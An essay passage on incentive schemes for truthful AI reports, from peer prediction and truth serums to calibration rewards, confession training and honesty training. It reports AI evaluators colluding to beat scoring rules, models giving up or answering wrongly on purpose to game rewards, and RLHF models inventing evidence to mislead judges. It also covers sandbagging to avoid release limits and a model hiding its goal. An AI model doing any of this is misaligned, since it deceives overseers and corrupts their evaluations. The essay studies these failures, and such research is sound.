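| "worn" | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| "sound" | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.06 |

Under the Peer Truth Serum, an AI earns the most by reporting its reading honestly, whatever that reading is. A "worn" reading raises the chance that the other AI will say "worn" from 17 to 43 percent, and the payment rewards that increase. The manager doesn't need to know how many bearings are worn, because he can count the reports. If both AIs always say "sound", that answer makes up 100 percent of reports and each match pays 1 point, compared with an average of 1.31 points for honest reports.

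### The Bayesian truth serum

The manager has a hundred motors to count, but some evaluators have only one question. For them, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer. If respondent $r$ answers $k$, she scores

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar x_j \log\frac{y_j^r}{\bar x_j}.$$

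Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of respondents who answered $j$, $y_j^r$ is her prediction of that share, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The first term, the information score, is positive if her answer is more common than the respondents predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero if she predicts the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

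The information score favours honesty because a respondent's own view is evidence about what others think. Suppose many AIs like the manager's two examine the same motor. Those that read "worn" predict that 43 percent will say "worn", and those that read "sound" predict 12 percent. If the bearing is worn, 80 percent say "worn", but the geometric mean of all the predictions for that answer is only 33 percent. With natural logarithms, "worn" then gets an information score of 0.88 and "sound" gets −1.14. If the bearing is sound, "worn" gets −0.29 and "sound" gets 0.06.

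An AI that has read "worn" thinks the bearing has a 47 percent chance of being worn. It therefore expects a reward of 0.26 for saying "worn" and −0.50 for saying "sound". An AI that has read "sound" expects 0.03 for saying "sound" and −0.26 for saying "worn".

Prelec's guarantee holds for very large groups whose members start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed and differ only in what each has observed. The evaluator doesn't have to know those shared beliefs, unlike in a scheme that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005.

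### Payment as a measure of shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, show that many of these schemes have a common basis. They propose paying each respondent according to the mutual information between her report $X$ and another respondent's report $Y$,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

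The fraction compares how often a pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two respondents answered independently. The total is zero if one report does not help predict the other.

By a basic theorem of information theory, processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. A respondent who misreports is processing her own observation, so she can't raise the mutual information. The mutual information between the two lift AIs' reports is 0.058 bits per motor when both are honest. It falls to 0.025 if one of them changes half its "worn" readings to "sound" at random, and to zero if that AI always reports "sound".

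Kong and Schoenebeck can estimate the mutual information from the reports alone when there are very many similar questions. They prove that honesty is then each respondent's best strategy, whatever the others do. They derive the main results for Prelec's scheme from the same framework.

If an AI says "sound" whenever it reads "worn" and "worn" whenever it reads "sound", its answers are false but lose no information. Anyone who knows about the swap can recover every reading, and the mutual information is still 0.058 bits. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful scheme can reward honest answers strictly more than answers relabelled in this way unless it uses knowledge of the respondents' prior beliefs. The manager could easily detect a complete reversal, since 83 percent of the reports would be "worn".

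### When respondents coordinate

In most of these schemes honesty is an equilibrium, meaning each respondent does best by answering honestly if the others do. Lehmann contrasts this with checking answers against the facts, where honesty is best whatever others do, and advises against peer prediction wherever checking is possible.

Honest reporting may not be the equilibrium that pays respondents the most. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives an example in which customers review a plumber who has an 80 percent chance of being good. A good plumber satisfies 90 percent of customers and a bad one 15 percent. A website compares two reviews and pays each customer $1.54 if both report good service and $2.62 if both report bad service. If the other customer is honest, an honest review earns $1 more on average than a false one, whatever service the customer received.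 But two honest customers earn an average of $1.40 each, while they would earn $2.62 each if both always reported bad service.

With four or more respondents, Jurca and Faltings can choose payments that prevent everyone from settling on the same simple lie. The main idea is to reward a review when all but one of the others agree with it, since honest reviews of even a good plumber will sometimes include a bad one. They add that no scheme can work if all the respondents collude and share the payments, for example because one agent controls every account.

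Payments based on counts don't solve this problem either. Suppose both lift AIs say "worn" for every motor with an even serial number and "sound" for the rest. They always agree, and each answer makes up half the total, so the Peer Truth Serum pays them 2 points per motor, compared with 1.31 for honest answers. The mutual information between their reports is one bit per motor, about 17 times as much as between honest reports. Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each respondent's report depends only on her private observation, and these reports depend on the serial number instead.

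The respondents must also observe the same thing. *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018) assumes that honest answers to a question are independent draws from one distribution. This is plausible for whether a handyman arrived on time, but not for whether people liked a film, since a fan of action films may learn little about what others thought from his own opinion.

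According to Lehmann, evidence that these schemes make people more truthful is "limited and generally weak", partly because most of the schemes are too complicated to explain to participants. In one of the more promising studies, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment rules. People paid for how closely they matched expert forecasters' predictions were about as accurate as those paid according to real outcomes. But the researchers had also paid the experts according to real outcomes, so the study still relied on checking answers.

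### Surprisingly likely answers

Goel applied the idea to a single language model in 2023. Language models often repeat popular misconceptions, such as that Adam and Eve ate an apple, although the Bible doesn't name the fruit. Instead of choosing the answer $r$ that the model considers most likely after the question $q$, Goel chose the one with the highest ratio

$$\frac{P(r\mid q)}{P(r\mid \text{"?"})},$$

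where the denominator is the answer's probability after a bare question mark. If someone asks which Dutch city has the government's headquarters, this ratio favours The Hague over Amsterdam, a more common word in general.

Goel tested the method on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, rose by up to 24 percentage points, though it didn't improve on some categories of question. Goel only had the models choose from a list of answers, and didn't train them on the ratio. Goel notes that the theory doesn't directly apply to a language model, which isn't a crowd of people who make separate observations and choose what to report.

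### Weak experts and stronger respondents

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, with and without seeing another's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

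The final score is the average of the scores for all pairs of answers. If the expert's probabilities are right, the expected score for a pair equals the mutual information between the two answers. The expert doesn't have to check whether an answer is true, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law and set aside the correct answers. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they had four copies of the original model answer questions and told one copy to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, restored most of the lost accuracy. This method worked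 better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

They also tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the respondents were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often predict an answer by itself, while a weak one has to rely on the other respondent's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback.

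Other results are less favourable. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. They point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong variable are always low, but this doesn't explain a negative one. Averages by subject matched accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, but the correlation was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

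In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models. The best result came from an expert with 7 billion parameters scoring respondents with 1.5 billion, so a weaker expert was not always better.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and earns the highest reward of any equilibrium. A second theorem allows the models' beliefs to differ, provided there are many respondents and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population. Both theorems apply to the case where one model deceives while the others are honest. In an experiment with four respondents and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two respondents were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, although its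 results were mixed when three respondents were deceptive.

### One model as its own crowd

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained a model with the Bayesian truth serum to try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Each prompt contained a true/false question and a user's opinion about it. The model answered and predicted what percentage of people would say "true". Sixty-four answers from the same model served as the crowd, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

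Mytsyk and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 100 new questions. When the user stated an opinion, the model changed its answer on 23 percent of the questions before training and 4 percent afterwards. Its accuracy when the user did this rose from 80 to 93 percent. They also tried other rewards, which produced the following changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Change in how often the answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
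|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

The full scheme reduced sycophancy about as much as a reward for correct answers, but the results in the table cast doubt on the theoretical explanation. The prediction score alone produced most of the reduction, even though it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis can't explain this. One of their untested suggestions is that the prompt discouraged agreement by promising a reward for answers more common than expected. The robust version failed, although it was designed to make honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, while the Peer Truth Serum succeeded with a weaker guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues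 ran each version only once.

The result also didn't transfer well to other models. Of four others with 3 to 4 billion parameters, only Phi-3 changed its answers significantly less often on the true/false questions, and for Phi-3 the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which stage of training to keep. On a second benchmark, where the user pushes back over several turns, all five models held their position longer on average, three significantly. When correct answers are available, a model can instead be trained on examples that pair them with invented user opinions, which reduced answer changes to 1 percent with about an eightieth of the computation.

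### Errors that respondents share

In this experiment, the model could often produce the right answer but abandoned it under pressure, so the scheme only had to make its answers honest. The 64 answers are samples of what one model believes, and Mytsyk and colleagues say that these beliefs need not be correct. If all 64 are the same confident but false answer, each earns zero. That is less than agreement would earn under the plain scheme, but training still does not push the model away from the false answer.

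The lift manager would have the same difficulty with two copies of one AI. If electrical interference makes a healthy motor look worn, both copies misread it in the same way and earn the reward for agreeing. He could instead use AIs from different developers, which may make less closely related mistakes. But Mytsyk and colleagues cite work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who warn that polling language models doesn't reliably improve accuracy and can amplify misconceptions the models share.

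Property penalties have the opposite weakness, because they depend on the evaluator's beliefs. They would punish two AIs that independently discovered a bad batch of bearings, while peer prediction would reward both. An evaluator could use the two methods together, and each would catch some of what the other misses. For example, answering by the serial-number rule earns more than answering honestly under the Peer Truth Serum, but a property penalty would catch it because it reports 50 worn bearings in a hundred, which the manager considers practically impossible.

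Together they still don't rule out the posterior sampler, which draws its answers from the evaluator's own beliefs. Two copies of a model could compute the same pseudorandom draws from the wording of each question, without communicating. Their answers would always match and would rarely have a penalised property. If they answered "worn" for 10 percent of motors and "sound" for 90 percent, the Peer Truth Serum would give them an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2 points per motor. Two honest AIs that never misread a trace would get the same score, and any honest pair that sometimes disagreed would get less.

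## Whether training arrives at truthful answers

When truthful and invented answers earn the same reward, the lift manager gets whichever policy training happens to produce. (The calculations below about competing habits, lifts, expected rewards and the cost of confessing come from no source.)

### The commenter's doubt and Cotra's reply

The commenter who proposed the 2022 scheme doubted that rewarding apparent truth-telling would produce truthful AIs. The commenter did not share some people's intuition that truthfulness is a natural strategy that gradient descent will easily find. Everyday questions contain vague, complicated concepts that people find useful but that may not match any sharp division in nature. An AI has to learn how people understand the world before it can answer such questions correctly, and it needs the same knowledge to find people's errors. It can earn more reward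 by exploiting those errors than by telling the truth.

Even "Is this bearing worn?" is a question of this kind. Every bearing loses some metal in use, and mechanics call it worn once the loss is enough to worry them. The vibration trace doesn't show how much loss that is, so the AI has to learn it from people. By then it already knows a good deal about how to predict what the manager will believe. The doubt is weaker for questions with exact answers, such as whether a program prints the right number.

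Cotra expected better reward schemes to narrow the gap but not to close it. She replied that other advances, combined with a smaller gap, might get gradient descent to favour honesty overall. She mentioned interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, and "a certain type of regularization". Regularisation makes training favour some solutions for reasons other than their reward.

A simple model shows how the two would work together. Suppose an AI has an honest habit and an evaluation-simulating habit, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a habit by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the reward it earned and $\eta$ is the speed of learning. If honesty earns $\Delta$ less per round, the odds of honesty after $t$ rounds are

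$$\frac{H_t}{S_t} = \frac{H_0}{S_0}\,e^{-\eta\Delta t}.$$

When the lift manager pays in proportion to his belief, the gap is 8 points per hundred motors. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the honest habit starts out 1,000 times as common as the other, the two become equally common after about 86 rounds. With a gap of 0.8 points, this takes about 860 rounds, and with no gap, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1.

These figures are only an illustration, because real training adjusts parameters that many habits share. But they show how much the outcome depends on the starting odds when the gap is small.

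### Training with calibration rewards

Several recent experiments train language models to report honestly how likely their own answers are to be right. Ordinary training gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as careful reasoning, so the model gains nothing by admitting doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer, and subtracted a squared-error penalty from its reward:

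$$R = C - (q - C)^2.$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the answer matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. The method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), was presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

One might worry that the model would give answers it knows to be wrong, because it can be certain about those. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out to

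$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term disappears when the model states its real probability of being right. The model's reward is then $p^2$, which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct. The penalty applies to each answer separately, so one bad forecast can't cancel another, as it can under many measures of calibration.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. After this training, the model answered 62.1 percent of questions correctly, compared with 63.0 percent after ordinary training and 39.7 percent before training.

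*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic reward instead. The reward is $\log \hat p$ if the model's answer is correct and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it is wrong, where $\hat p$ is the model's stated confidence. The 8-billion-parameter model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy in both experiments, in percentage points.

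| Experiment | Benchmark | Before training | After ordinary training | After calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six others, after training on HotpotQA | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Three maths benchmarks | 39 | 26 | 10 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 34.6 | not tested | 2.3 |
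| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 53.2 | not tested | 8.2 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | MedQA, after training on TriviaQA | 44.8 | not tested | 11.5 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | CommonsenseQA, after training on TriviaQA | 28.2 | not tested | 29.3 |

A second comparison by Bani-Harouni and colleagues gives 10.6 points for QAMPARI instead of 8.2.

Isha Puri, a lead author on the RLCR paper, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this only for subjects outside the training data. On HotpotQA and maths, ordinary training reduced calibration error, though much less than RLCR did.

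The benefits carried over only partly to new subjects. After RLCR, the model's confidence on the six other benchmarks was still off by 21 points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. The model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained became much better calibrated on medical questions but no better on common-sense questions.

Good calibration also doesn't mean the model assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. After RLCR, a randomly chosen correct answer on HotpotQA had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69 percent of the time, up from 54 percent before training. On TriviaQA, the logarithmic reward raised this figure from 59 to 86 percent.

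### Rewards that teach a model to give up

A model can exploit the logarithmic reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns practically the maximum reward, just as a correct answer with full confidence does. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented this by generating each answer first and training only the confidence that followed, so accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63 percent.

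Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe when a model learns to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. For the reward to be safe, stating the real probability of being correct must earn the most on average, as under any proper scoring rule, and $f(c)$ must be at least as large as $g(c)$ at every level of confidence.

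RLCR only just meets the second condition. At a confidence of zero, its reward is zero whether the answer is correct or wrong. If the squared penalty were twice as large, a correct answer with zero confidence would get −1 and a wrong one 0. A model that honestly stated its probability $p$ of being correct would then have an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between zero and one half. On such questions, it could get a higher reward, zero, by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence.

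Tan and colleagues tested this on three small models. The table shows the percentage of questions that one of them, a 3-billion-parameter model, answered correctly after training on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| RLCR with twice the penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
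| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Squared-error penalty alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The unsafe rewards did the most harm on hard questions, where giving up gets the highest reward. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

However, the incentives didn't always predict the result. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, doubling the penalty cut accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, another maths dataset, it lowered accuracy by less than half a point, even though the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. Training on BigMath may have missed the strategy with the higher reward, or the model may have given up only on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

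Training can also fall short of a good policy. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe combines features of the squared and logarithmic scores. The best policy under this reward would solve as many problems as possible, but after training with it, the same model solved only 33 percent of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53 percent after training for correctness alone.

All three groups checked every answer against a known correct one, so their experiments show that training can find calibrated reports, but not that it can do so without correct answers to check against.

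Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could judge the answers instead. Then $C$ in the RLCR formula would record whether the judge approved, and $p$ would be the probability of approval. The model would learn to give the answer most likely to be approved and to state that likelihood accurately. If the lift manager scored reports this way, truthful reports with full confidence would earn 90 − 10 = 80 points, and a hundred confident reports of "sound" would earn 100. That gap is twice as large as under his original scheme, which gave one point for each answer he believed.

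### Training on the judgement of fallible evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the reward comes from imperfect human judgement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training chatbots. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training rewards the first model for outputs with high predicted scores.

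In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot responses and one on judgements of arguments about such stories. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated people in a pilot study, who checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

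Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer, with the story available, and ten minutes for each program. Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were correct hardly more often.

The trained models were also harder to judge. With the specialised reward model, the share of answers about stories that people judged wrongly rose from 43 to 59 percent, when random guessing would have given 50 percent. People approved 65 percent of the wrong answers, up from 41 percent. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for its answer, and some of its false arguments were consistent. In the other task, the model's programs became less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

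Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary training. A 2026 re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training was highly unusual. The software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, to about 480. GPT-4o, asked to check the shortened versions, judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

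When the reviewers ran the original software themselves, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. They then switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to 50 percent.

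This reverses the result in one setting, but the missing text doesn't fully explain the difference. When the reviewers restored the original faults but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the new model or the reasoning step must explain part of the difference. The reviewers didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain with the specialised reward model. They also found smaller faults in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that task.

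The original researchers told the reviewers that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators can't check everything either. The reviewers replied that the paper doesn't mention this. An evaluator without the story is the more realistic case for the lift manager. But his AI can read the vibration traces, while the model in the original experiment usually didn't have enough information to determine the right answer. Neither group trained a model that had the whole story against a reward model that didn't, which would have shown whether the model gives the answer its information supports or one that sounds right.

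### Confessions

OpenAI has tried to get honest reports from models that have already learned to deceive their evaluator. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model first does its task and earns a reward as usual. It then writes a separate report, the confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether its own answer did so. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps its first reward whatever it admits, including that it used a trick.

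Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward, even if the judge can sometimes be fooled. For example, if a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time.

The lift manager could benefit from the same difference. If the AI confesses that it said a worn bearing in motor 14 was in good condition, he can confirm this by opening that motor, whereas if it claims to have nothing to confess, he would have to open all hundred motors to be sure.

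In one experiment, OpenAI's model had to write letters whose sentences had a set number of words. A weaker model that couldn't count well judged the letters. OpenAI's model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge also rewarded the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly 100 percent of its failures.

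The experiment had no comparison run in which the model learned the trick without confession training. One critic thought that the model's confessions might have improved anyway, and that confession training could have made the model more thorough instead of more honest. An OpenAI researcher conceded that the comparison was missing but expected that confessions would not have improved without the training.

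In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, the trained model was more likely to admit that it had broken a requirement. The exception was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its release.

The judge doesn't need correct answers, so OpenAI can add confessions to any training task, which would make the method attractive for questions that nobody can check. But the hardest case is an AI that does something no human would notice and then reports what a human would have concluded. As a critic of the method pointed out, a confession that "nothing went wrong" would be just as hard for the judge to verify, and therefore to reward, as the original answer.

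Even a true confession may be too complicated for the judge to understand. The critic imagined a 0.1 percent chance that the judge notices hidden tampering, and a 5 percent chance that it misunderstands a confession and marks it as inaccurate. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better to stay silent. Confessing is the better choice only if the penalty for hiding tampering that the judge then discovers is more than 50 times the penalty for a rejected confession.

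One of the OpenAI researchers replied that they are exploring judges with more computing power than the model they judge, along with a heavy penalty for leaving out any form of tampering. He also argued that a model is safer confessing if it can't predict perfectly what the judge will notice. That argument is strongest for obvious tricks and much weaker for a camera hack that relies on physics no human understands, because the judge couldn't discover the hack or understand the confession.

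### Teaching honesty by example

In Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared honesty methods that relied mainly on examples of honest behaviour instead of rewards. They ran each method on Anthropic's five test settings for dishonesty. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the user seems harmless, but picks wrong answers when the user says he wants to steal his neighbour's wifi password. The correct answers are evidence that the model knows the wrong ones are false.

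The best method was to train the models to imitate honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. For example, one prompt tells the model to play a car technician who downplays dangerous faults. When the user asks whether it has deceptive instructions, the model in the example admits that it does. None of the examples came from the five test settings, so the models had to apply what they learned to new kinds of lies.

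This training raised the average share of honest responses from 27 to 52 percent, and adding instructions to be honest raised it to 65 percent. The combination reached about 80 percent or more in three of the settings. The combination worked least well on a model that Anthropic had trained to conceal its goal. On that model, honesty training alone reached 36 percent and instructions alone reached 10 percent. Wang and colleagues aren't certain how well that model understands its own goal, so 100 percent may be impossible.

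They also tried to detect lies by asking a model whether its own statements were true. Given a random lie and a random honest statement, the model rated the lie as more suspicious 82 percent of the time. Training it on the honest examples raised this to 88 percent. Methods that read or changed the model's internal activations did worse than simple training and prompting, so in these tests interpretability had not yet provided the help that Cotra hoped for in 2022.

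These results are better evidence that honesty can spread to questions without labels than the calibration experiments are, but they don't show that it would last if lying were rewarded. Wang and colleagues trained on the honest examples last, so no later reward could undo their effect. In the simple model of two competing habits, an increase in honesty from 27 to 65 percent multiplies the odds of honesty by five. A reward gap of 8 points per round would cancel that advantage in about 20 rounds, and a gap of 0.8 points in about 200.
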